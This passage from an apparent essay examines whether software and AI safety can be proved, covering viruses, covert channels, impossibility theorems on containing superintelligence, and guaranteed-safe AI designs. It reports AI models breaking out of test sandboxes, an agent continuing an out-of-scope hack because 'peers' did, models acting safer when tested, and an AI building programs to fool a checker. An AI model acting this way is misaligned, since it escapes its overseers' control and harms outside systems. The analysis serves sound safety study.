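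A virus can take over a system without exploiting a programming error. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes experiments, begun in 1983, that avoided implementation flaws and used only what the systems' security policies allowed. On one Unix machine, Cohen put a virus in a program that displayed the file system, then announced the program on the users' bulletin board. In each of five trials, the virus gave him every privilege on the machine within an hour.

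Secrecy rules don't prevent virus attacks. A military system may let information move from public files to secret ones but never back. A virus in a public program can then infect secret programs, although it can't send their contents out. A rule that lets information move only from more trusted programs to less trusted ones would stop the infection. But if the secret programs are also the more trusted ones, the two rules together forbid all movement between the levels.

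Cohen thought that complete isolation would give complete protection, but that people would usually find it unacceptable. His analysis also left two other possibilities. A system could limit both sharing and how far information travels, or it could do without general interpretation. The pump controller does without it, because it runs one fixed program and treats every pressure reading as a number. (A buffer overrun could undo this protection by letting an attacker turn data into instructions.)

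Slightly limiting a system's ability to run programs contained in data can leave it almost as useful. Microsoft Office documents can contain macros, small programs that attackers have long used to spread viruses. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet. Few people needed macros from strangers, so most users lost little. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. But attackers switched to other kinds of file, so the fall in macro attachments overstates the gain in safety.

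### Lampson's confinement problem

Isolation is also harder than it sounds. Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except the person who called it.

Suppose a customer gives financial records to a tax program that somebody else wrote. The program might copy the records to a file that its owner can read, or send them in a message. It might even leak information through the bill. If the price can be anything from £10.00 to £10.99, the pence can represent any two-digit number. The customer may notice if the program calculates the tax wrongly, but as *A Note on the Confinement Problem* points out, a leak generally leaves no sign.

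An operating system can stop the program from writing files or sending messages, and the customer can insist on a fixed price. That leaves covert channels, which carry information through something nobody intended for communication.

One of Lampson's examples uses file locks. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The tax program, which may only read files, can signal a 1 by keeping a file open for one second and a 0 by leaving it closed for one second. Once a second, another program run by the tax program's owner tries to open that file for writing, and reads a refusal as 1 and a success as 0. A 16-digit card number takes 54 bits, so the tax program can leak one in under a minute.

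The tax program could also signal by varying how heavily it uses the disk, which affects how fast other programs run. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov lists power consumption as another way to signal. The Spectre attack sends its secret through the processor's cache in much the same way.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson proposes letting the customer decide in advance everything that a program can put into a covert channel. The operating system must then enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. These measures waste time, whereas charging a fixed price adds almost no overhead. Closing covert channels in modern processors can also slow programs down. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich measured slowdowns of 14% to 39% from Linux's defences against Retbleed, an attack related to Spectre.

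People often tolerate a slow leak instead. Under the US Defense Department's 1985 security criteria, a covert channel of less than one bit a second was acceptable in most settings. That rate is enough to leak a card number in a little over a minute, but far too slow to copy a large database.

People also have to configure the isolation correctly. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, exploited a configuration flaw in a British test environment to reach the internet.

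### Languages in which every program finishes

Designers can also restrict the programming language, as Summerfield proposed, so that every loop has a limit and every program finishes. Programmers can still write code for sorting, compression, encryption and any other task whose running time they can limit in advance.

They cannot write an interpreter for the same language, meaning a program that can run every other program in it. Suppose somebody had written one called `run(p, x)`, which outputs the number that program *p* outputs on input *x*. Then this program would also belong to the language:

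```
onemore(p):
    output run(p, p) + 1
```

If `onemore` receives its own text, it outputs one more than `run(onemore, onemore)`. But `run(onemore, onemore)` is defined as the number `onemore` outputs when it receives its own text, so that number would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible. Since every program in the restricted language finishes, `run` cannot exist there. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because `onemore` would run forever on its own text.

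Programmers can recover most of the interpreter's usefulness with a step limit, because the language allows an interpreter that runs any program for up to a given number of steps and reports if the program hasn't finished. At a billion steps a second, a limit of 10<sup>18</sup> steps would take about 32 years to reach. The functions that the language can't express at all take even longer to compute. The standard example, the Ackermann function, grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits.

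The verified compiler CompCert is good evidence that practical code loses little by being written in a restricted language. Most of it is written in Rocq's own language, which is less restrictive than Summerfield's but also requires every program to finish. Web servers and operating systems are harder because they are supposed to run indefinitely. Their designers can write the code that handles each request in a restricted language and the endless loop around it in an ordinary one.

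However, a guarantee that a program will finish is weak if the program may take 32 years. A tighter limit gives a more useful guarantee but excludes more programs that people want, as users of Linux's eBPF verifier have found. Programmers also have to choose a sensible limit for each loop and decide what should happen when the program reaches it.

### Four separate costs

The costs of safety fall into at least four categories. A checker may refuse good programs because it can't tell that they are safe. Designers may give up functions on purpose, such as macros from the internet. The system may run more slowly, and people may have to do more work to build it. A measure can be expensive in one of these ways and nearly free in the others:

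| Measure | Good programs refused | Functions given up | Speed | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBound's checks on existing C code | Hardly any | None | 67% slower on average | Little |
| Linux's eBPF verifier | Some | Endless loops | Little or no loss once a program is running | Rewriting refused programs |
| The original seL4 proof | None | Running on several processor cores | Little or no loss | About 20 person-years |
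| Rust for new Android code | Some | None | Similar to C and C++ | Possibly less than for C++ |

Designers can often trade one drawback for another. Rust's run-time bounds checks slow programs slightly but let the compiler reject fewer of them. Sun's extension of the eBPF verifier also rejects fewer programs, but finding the proofs takes computing time. Using AI models to write proofs reduces the labour without slowing the finished program.

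Restrictions can also leave a system just as useful. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem shows that a gatekeeper can sometimes admit every program people need and no forbidden ones. So the fourth step of the argument against absolute safety, that restrictions reduce function, is true only of restrictions that exclude something people want.

Restricting a program can even let the whole system do more. Web browsers can run strangers' code with reasonable safety because they isolate each site's code from the user's files. Without this isolation, users would have to trust the programmers of every site they visit or turn the code off. The eBPF verifier similarly lets administrators add functions to a running kernel with less risk that an honest mistake will crash the machine. Comparing a restricted program with an unrestricted one misses this benefit, because a careful owner might never have run the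 unrestricted one.

### When the proved code is faster

Encryption is the best example of safety with almost no downside for users. In 2017 Mozilla replaced Firefox's code for Curve25519, a common method for agreeing on a secret key, with code that researchers had proved correct. Mozilla reported that the new code was more than 20% faster on 64-bit computers.

In 2024 Amazon reported an even larger gain for RSA, an older method that many websites use to prove their identity. New code that had been proved correct produced 33% to 94% more signatures per second on the company's Graviton2 processors, depending on key size.

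Hand-tuned encryption code gets its speed from complicated tricks, and a mistake in one of them may affect so few inputs that no test finds it. Programmers who can't rule out such mistakes have a reason to prefer simpler, slower code. With a proof, they can use the faster version and know that it computes the same result as the simpler code.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefits of verification, because the older code was not necessarily as fast as possible. A programmer with enough time might have reached the same speed without a proof. Still, the comparisons show that verified code can compete with hand-tuned code in programs where speed matters a great deal.

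Encryption is also unusually well suited to proof. Its specifications are short pieces of mathematics, the code is small and seldom changes, and the same few functions run on billions of devices, so the work of one proof benefits many users. A company's payroll program has none of these advantages. Its rules change every year, and often nobody has written them down completely. Each change could require a new specification and a new proof, and if that takes too long, the company may put off improvements that its staff want, leaving the program less useful than it could be.

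### Removing hacking from an AI model

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone could download and run it. A company can't recall weights after people have downloaded them, so Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to attackers before publishing the weights.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

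Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a version trained without them. Both models had to write working attacks on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. They received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

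The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved only 33.3%. Removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could download that one.

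The model is still very good at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the 58.2% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It's unclear whether the model would have done better at ordinary programming without the cuts, because the comparison that Maier describes covers only hacking.

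Lowering the hacking score to a harmless level would probably reduce the model's usefulness more. Understanding how programs work includes understanding much of how they fail, so the remaining 81% may come largely from general coding ability. Defenders need the same skill. The models that found decades-old overruns in FFmpeg and EDK II did so by reading code as an attacker would, and Moonshot argues that open models can help people check old code that rarely gets a security review.

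### A model that has to fail the task

Microsoft proposes to restrict what its models do rather than what they know. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft code of conduct that puts human control first and is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

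Suppose an agent has to update a program on a company's server but isn't allowed to restart the server. While looking through the files, it finds an administrator's password that would let it finish the job. Under Microsoft's draft, it would have to leave the password alone and report that it could not complete the update.

The company loses some time, since a person now has to restart the server or give the agent permission. How much less useful such a rule makes the system overall depends on how often the other rules block work the owner would have approved. If they do so several times a day, people will be tempted to give the agent every permission in advance, much as programmers stop reading warnings from a tool that raises too many false alarms.

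The rule could also make the agent more useful. An owner who expects an agent to use any password it finds has to keep it away from important machines or watch everything it does. If the owner has good reason to believe the agent will stop at a restriction, they can safely let it work on more machines with less supervision.

Stopping can itself do harm when the agent is halfway through a task. If it shuts down the old version of a hospital's records system and then finds that it isn't allowed to start the new one, the staff have no working records system. The agent could avoid this by first checking that it has every permission it will need, or by keeping the old system ready to restart. Both precautions take extra work, but the hospital can still get the update.

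## Do the impossibility theorems apply to highly capable AI systems?

The impossibility theorems apply to AI systems because AI systems are computer programs. They rule out a checker that is right about every possible system, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Some researchers argue that no such proof is possible for a highly capable system, because it would have to be able to run any program, match people at every task, or rewrite itself. Each argument depends on a premise that a useful system may not have to satisfy.

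### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that nobody could reliably contain an AI system far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They describe such a system as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The system is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise.

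Such a strategy needs a procedure that decides, for any *R* and *D*, whether harm will follow. The proof that no such procedure exists reuses the three-line program, but with "harm humans" as the last line. The program runs that line only if *M*, the program it simulates, stops.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

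This reply isn't enough on its own, because one program can be as hard to predict as all programs together. An interpreter is a single program, but predicting what it does on every input requires predicting every program it could run. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its language contains an operation that harms people.

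CSER rejects the first assumption, arguing that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, so designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues had already dismissed restricted programs as useless for helping with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which they think requires a machine with an unrestricted language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

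They may be partly right about this, since AI agents now routinely write and run new programs, and forbidding this would make the agents much less useful. But a system can run any program without giving it the means to do harm. The proof itself relies on this, since its three-line program is harmless while simulating *M*, whatever *M* does, because *M* has no access to the outside world. Similarly, a designer could try to prove that code written by an AI never reaches the network, without predicting anything else about that code.

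*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that powerful enough AI will behave unpredictably. But a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still be predictable in the one respect that a given guarantee depends on.

Isolation works less well when a system's purpose is to produce output for people to use. The simulated *M* is harmless partly because nobody acts on its results. If people follow an AI's advice, bad advice reaches them through the same channel as good advice.

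The definition of containment is also stricter than most people need. A strategy that stopped the machine whenever it could not rule out harm might prevent every harm, but it would not count as containment because it would sometimes stop harmless actions.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to illustrate how hard such questions can be. It asks which Turing machine with a given number of states writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer for five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines with a proof checked by the proof assistant Rocq. The general problem is still undecidable, but this result shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can be solved.

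### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

A second argument doesn't require the system to run arbitrary programs. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a system that either answers a question or says "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
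- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

They prove that no system can have all three. In their main example, the system *A* has to say whether a given program always stops. Suppose that *A* itself always finishes and gives the same answer every time. Then somebody can write this program:

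```
puzzle():
    if A(puzzle) = "always stops", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If *A* answers "always stops", the program loops forever, so the answer is false. If *A* answers "doesn't always stop", the program stops, so that answer is also false. A safe *A* must therefore answer "don't know", and the program then stops.

Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops. So a human can solve a problem that *A* can't, and *A* is not an AGI by this definition. The proof depends on trusting *A* because someone who doubted *A*'s safety could not rule out that *A* wrongly answers "always stops".

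The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. Instead of running *A*, its puzzle program takes as input a program and a record of *A*'s work on that program, and checks each step of the record. If the record is genuine and ends in "always stops", the puzzle program runs the given program on the same input and outputs something different from the result. Otherwise it stops. If *A* ever approved the puzzle program, somebody could give the puzzle program its own text and the record of the approval. It would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

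Because the definition of AGI includes the word "always", one unsolved problem is enough to disqualify a system, even if it solves every problem that anyone has ever wanted to solve. Somebody designed that unsolved problem to depend on the system's own answer. People fail this kind of test too. If someone asks Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be false, so an honest Alice has to stay silent. Bob, who trusts her never to say anything false, can correctly say that she won't answer "no". This doesn't make Bob cleverer than Alice, and he couldn't truthfully answer a similar question about his own answer.

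Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't trying to show that human reasoning is superior, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, somewhat speculatively, that problems about the AI system itself may be plausible once systems are general-purpose. Training a new version of *A* to solve the old puzzle doesn't help, since somebody can write another puzzle about the new version.

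Relaxing the word "never" in the definition of safety doesn't remove the problem. In one variant, *A* may give probabilities, as long as they are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any such *A* that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but about which *A* must always say "don't know". Time limits don't remove the problem either. As with Pérez-Acle's deadlines, unless a safe *A* runs for almost the full time, it must say "don't know" about some program that a human can easily judge.

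The theorem also has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. It defines a system as safe if it makes no false claims, so a system that gives a poisoner a correct recipe can count as safe, as does one that says "don't know" to everything. In the later version of the paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan make this clearer by replacing "safe" with "accurate". They also replace "AGI" with "human-level reasoning" and define trust relative to a particular group of people, so the proof is available only to members of that group.

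### Systems that rewrite themselves

Even a proof that one particular AI system is safe might stop applying if the system can change itself. Suppose a system is safe today but will replace itself tonight with whatever program it finds in a certain file. Deciding whether tomorrow's version will be safe is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe, so no algorithm can do it for every possible file.

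A second AI could supervise the first, but somebody would have to check the second, and a third AI would need checking too. A supervisor much weaker than the system it supervises might miss a violation, and an equally capable one may be just as hard to verify as that system.

A system can keep a safety guarantee while it changes by switching to a new version only if that version comes with a machine-checked proof of safety. The checker must be somewhere no version can alter it, and the old version must keep running until the check is complete. If the first version is safe and every later one has a valid proof, all of them are safe.

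The supervisor in this arrangement can be far simpler than the system it supervises, like the small proof checker in Sun's proposal for the Linux verifier. The system has to give up safe improvements if it can't prove they are safe. How much this would slow its progress depends on how hard such proofs are to find, which no undecidability theorem establishes.

### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that designers should build guarantees in from the start. In their model, a program called a "judge" examines an AI system's input and output and approves or rejects the output. The system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every possible input. No algorithm can decide for every system whether it is aligned, but designers could begin with parts they have proved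 aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They could build infinitely many aligned systems this way without having to determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations. A language model produces one piece of text at a time and might never produce the piece that marks the end, so developers set a maximum length. But an agent calls the model in a loop, which could still run forever. The simplest remedy is to count steps across the whole system and end the run when the count reaches a limit.

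If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, one can in principle decide whether it is aligned by trying all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. As with ordinary software, this is practical only for very short inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest 2<sup>80</sup> inputs as a more tractable number. A million computers, each trying a billion inputs a second, would take about 38 years to try them all.

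Stopping alone isn't enough to make alignment decidable. This program stops on every input:

```
given a number n:
    simulate M for n steps
    if M has stopped by then, do harm
```

The program is harmless on every input exactly when *M* runs forever, so no algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it is harmless. The paper's title is therefore true only if input size is also limited or there is a single time limit for all inputs. The time limit has the same effect because the program can read only a limited amount of input before time runs out. Real systems have such limits.

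An easier method requires no decision in advance. The judge checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. For example, a program that estimates the probability that a photo shows a cat might return 1.3. A judge that accepts only numbers from 0 to 1 could replace this with 1. The final output is then always a valid probability, but it may be inaccurate, as it would be here if the photo showed a dog.

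The guarantee in this example is strong, but it may cover little. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that a system whose alignment is decidable isn't necessarily aligned. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several outputs, such as harmless-looking answers that together explain how to make a weapon.

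They also suggest giving the system a goal that makes continuing less and less attractive. It would receive a reward for what it achieves, minus a penalty that grows until it exceeds any possible reward. Unlike a counter, which works whatever the system has learned, this makes the system stop only if it has learned to pursue that goal. Whether a system has learned the goal its designers specified is the paper's original question.

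### Behaviour that nobody wrote

A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it will end, and a proof can start from that reason. The behaviour of a modern AI model comes instead from billions of numbers adjusted during training. The code that multiplies these numbers is short, and one could prove that it never overruns a buffer, but nothing about the model's advice would follow from that proof.

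In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) collects results on how hard it is to prove anything about the numbers themselves. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each unit has two cases, so 300 units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all of them would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) shows that deciding whether a system has any non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard (at least as difficult as those problems) for simple networks. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

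These are again worst-case results, and a clever tool may handle many real networks quickly. The more immediate problem is that training rewards behaviour on a finite set of examples, and a model may learn something that fits the examples but not the intention behind them. In work that Großmann cites, training a model to maximize an imperfect measure of quality improved its real quality at first, but further training reduced it.

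Großmann also quotes an AI agent from a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". No programmer had written this rule into the code, so a reviewer could not have found and deleted it.

Testing is weaker evidence for highly capable AI systems than for ordinary software. The 3/*n* rule requires the tests to resemble real use, and some models behave differently when the context suggests training or testing. In one experiment described by Großmann, models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that such tests can make a model look safer than it is. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI research demonstrates what a system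 can do, whereas safety research must show what nobody can make it do, even under untested conditions.

### An open world

A proof about the pump controller needs a model of one pump, one pipe and one sensor. A general AI assistant can affect anything its users can affect, so a proof that it never causes harm would need a model of much of the world.

Some relevant facts may be unknown when the system acts. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. Later a new disease appears that depends on a very similar bond, and the same work becomes useful for making the disease more dangerous, which the original request could not have revealed.

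The system's actions also change the world it has to predict. Großmann describes a study of software that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. More police record more crime there, and the software then sends still more. The study found that this can get out of control even if the officers accurately record the crime rate wherever they go. Their records still cover only the places where the software sent them.

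Several systems can also do harm together when each seems acceptable alone. Großmann cites an experiment with models that their developer had trained to follow a set of ethical principles. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but their solutions followed the principles less well. This result makes it risky to assume that individually safe systems will be safe together, though it doesn't prove otherwise, because the study didn't establish that each model was perfectly aligned to begin with.

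### No agreed definition of harm

The most basic obstacle is that nobody has an exact definition of harm to check an AI system against. People disagree about what counts as harm, and their views change, partly because of the AI systems they use. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* concludes from a mathematical model that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that people will have to agree on a smaller set of objectives.

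Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to prove that no finite specification can fully capture harm. Let *O* be the true answer to whether something is harmful, and *I* the specification. Young argues that the information they share is always less than the total information in *O*:

*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

But information theory alone guarantees only that the left side is no greater than the right. The two are equal if the specification settles every case. To rule out equality, one has to assume that harm depends on something the specification omits, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to prove. The assumption is plausible because, as Young points out, medicine has not managed to specify harm fully in thousands of years. The main evidence for the conclusion is therefore medicine's experience, not the inequality.

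Designers can avoid some of the problem by ruling out particular harms. Properties such as "never writes outside its memory" and "never sends data over the network" are exact enough to prove. Young suggests physical limits on a robot's speed and force, which work like a circuit breaker whatever the software does. Such limits don't require a general theory of harm, but a robot that obeys them can still give someone the wrong medicine.

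### Which obstacles matter more?

For most AI systems, practical obstacles matter more than the impossibility theorems. If a machine could correctly answer every exact question about any program, including whether it stops, all the theorems about checking programs would be irrelevant to its owner. But the owner would still have to tell it what counts as harm and how the world will respond to the AI's actions, and a mistake in either could let a dangerous system pass.

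Even if someone had an exact definition of harm and a perfect model of the world, the theorems would still rule out a checker that works for all programs. But a designer could try to build one system with a proof that it is safe. No theorem rules out such a proof in advance, though it might be extremely hard to find for a learned system.

Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable but thinks worst-case theorems are appropriate when people ask for general guarantees. That is reasonable if "general" means that one method must work for every system. A company that wants a guarantee for one system needs much less, and its first problem is usually the lack of an exact specification.

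The theorems matter more in practice when a capable system can choose what the checker sees. Programs that defeat a particular checker rarely arise by accident, but an AI trying to get past the checker can construct one. A gatekeeper facing such an AI can't rely on a quick test that is usually right. It has to either reject programs it can't prove safe or run them where it can block harmful operations.

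## Can an AI system be designed so that its safety can be proved?

Designers can build an AI system with provable safety properties if they can state each property exactly and describe the parts of the world it depends on. They can realistically do this for "this program never sends data over the network", but nobody is close to proving "this assistant never harms anyone".

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out an especially ambitious plan in which powerful hardware would refuse to run any program that doesn't carry a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification people have chosen. An AI could write both the program and the proof, and nobody would have to trust the AI.

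### Proofs from an untrusted author

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If writing a proof takes 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2<sup>100</sup> candidates, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. But the time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length, and a 300-line program can check proofs written in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics.

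Splitting a proof into parts makes the search far easier. If a proof splits into two separate halves of 50 choices each, there are about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> candidates in total. Programmers usually divide software into small functions anyway, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect proofs to follow the same divisions.

The same kind of check could apply to actions. For example, a drone's hardware might block takeoff until the AI controlling the drone supplies a proof that the planned flight obeys certain rules.

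Omohundro responds to the halting problem by arguing that nobody has to judge arbitrary programs, because designers can build systems to be verifiable and refuse to run any program they can't verify. This is consistent with the theorems about gatekeepers, though as usual it means refusing some safe programs.

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AI. They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if no proof of a safety property exists for a finite computer, there must be some way to violate that property, and a capable AI may find it. The argument is right in principle, but a real computer has far too many states to check, so a system may be safe even if nobody ever finds a proof. The lack of a known proof is therefore a reason to be cautious, but it isn't evidence that the system has a flaw.

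They also expect most of the programs people finally run to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which look too messy to verify. They think the strength of neural networks is learning, and that ordinary code could run what a network has learned just as efficiently. AI tools would extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as code. As a first test, they suggest training a network to sort spreadsheets and recovering a sorting algorithm from it.

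In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The sorting test wouldn't settle this, because programmers already know how to write sorting code but have never managed to write comparable rules for recognizing a cat.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods, which can also cover systems that contain neural networks. Each method needs three components:

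- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. The evidence can be a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

One of their narrow examples is an AI that translates C into Rust. For the Linux camera code, the specification could require the Rust version to give the same results as the C version and never to overrun a buffer. The world model would only have to describe what a camera, or an attacker pretending to be one, can send. The verifier could be an ordinary proof checker. (The Rust version would also have to reproduce the C version's wrong frame sizes, unless the specification made an exception for them.)

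The world model matters more for the pump controller. If the model assumes that the sensor is the right way round, the verifier can approve the controller that burst the pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that when modellers can't predict something, such as human behaviour, the model should allow a set of possibilities and the proof should cover them all. If the model allows the sensor to be either way round, the verifier will reject the controller. The designer could then add a mechanical limit that keeps the pump too slow to burst the pipe, so that the new proof wouldn't depend on the sensor.

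A proof that covers more possibilities is more trustworthy but harder to find. If the model includes everything people could do with an assistant's advice, it will include harmful uses of almost any advice, so the verifier will approve almost nothing.

A proof can also fail in reality because the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will really meet its specification with a probability of at least

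(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose each step lasts a second and *ε* is one in a million. This lower limit is then about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. The system may be much safer than that, since many errors in a model do no harm, but we can't conclude that from the proof. A 99% guarantee for a year would need an *ε* of about three in ten billion. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure would take about 300 years of observation without finding the model wrong.

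### Cells, brains and DNA

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that safety proofs will fail for the AI threats people worry about most, because those threats involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it covered only bugs in the software. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

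Physics, chemistry and biology don't give a verifier a complete set of rules for working out what happens to a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

Even with perfect rules, a model needs data about the starting conditions. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they point out that physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people must infer from observations.

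DNA synthesis is the hardest case in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. They want machines that synthesize DNA to run only jobs that come with a proof of safety, so that terrorists can't use AI to build a virus. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that a sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

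Defenders reply that a useful guarantee can be much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues propose synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The machine has to compare each order with a list of those pathogens, so the proof has to cover the comparison but not human biology. A new virus that isn't on the list could still get through. The machine could also refuse anything that resembles a listed pathogen, but then some researchers would have to wait for a person to review their harmless orders.

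Dalrymple and colleagues give two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can plan reliably, and if it can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is not very convincing, because an attacking AI needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way of causing the harm. People may also be unable to understand or check the AI's model.

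Their other reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, since testing relies on assumptions too. But Hatfield-Dodds objects that the method only replaces the problem of showing that the system is safe with the problem of showing that the world model is accurate, and would rather spend the time directly on working out what could go wrong and why.

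### A car that doesn't cause crashes

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* describes a more modest guarantee for a physical system. The car's computer runs on a verified kernel. Engineers estimate how often the sensors fail, as they would for other hardware. The car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for what it must do to avoid causing a crash.

A simplified rule for following distance shows how this can work. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The front car can't brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. The rear car keeps its speed for one second before it reacts, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or harder. The front car needs at least 30<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. The rear car needs at most 30 + 30<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 4), or 142.5 metres. The difference is less than 87 metres, so if the rear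 car starts 87 metres behind, it can't hit the front car.

A neural network can drive a car as long as a small program, proved correct, checks each command and brakes when the gap ahead gets too short. The network may still drive badly, but it can't override the braking.

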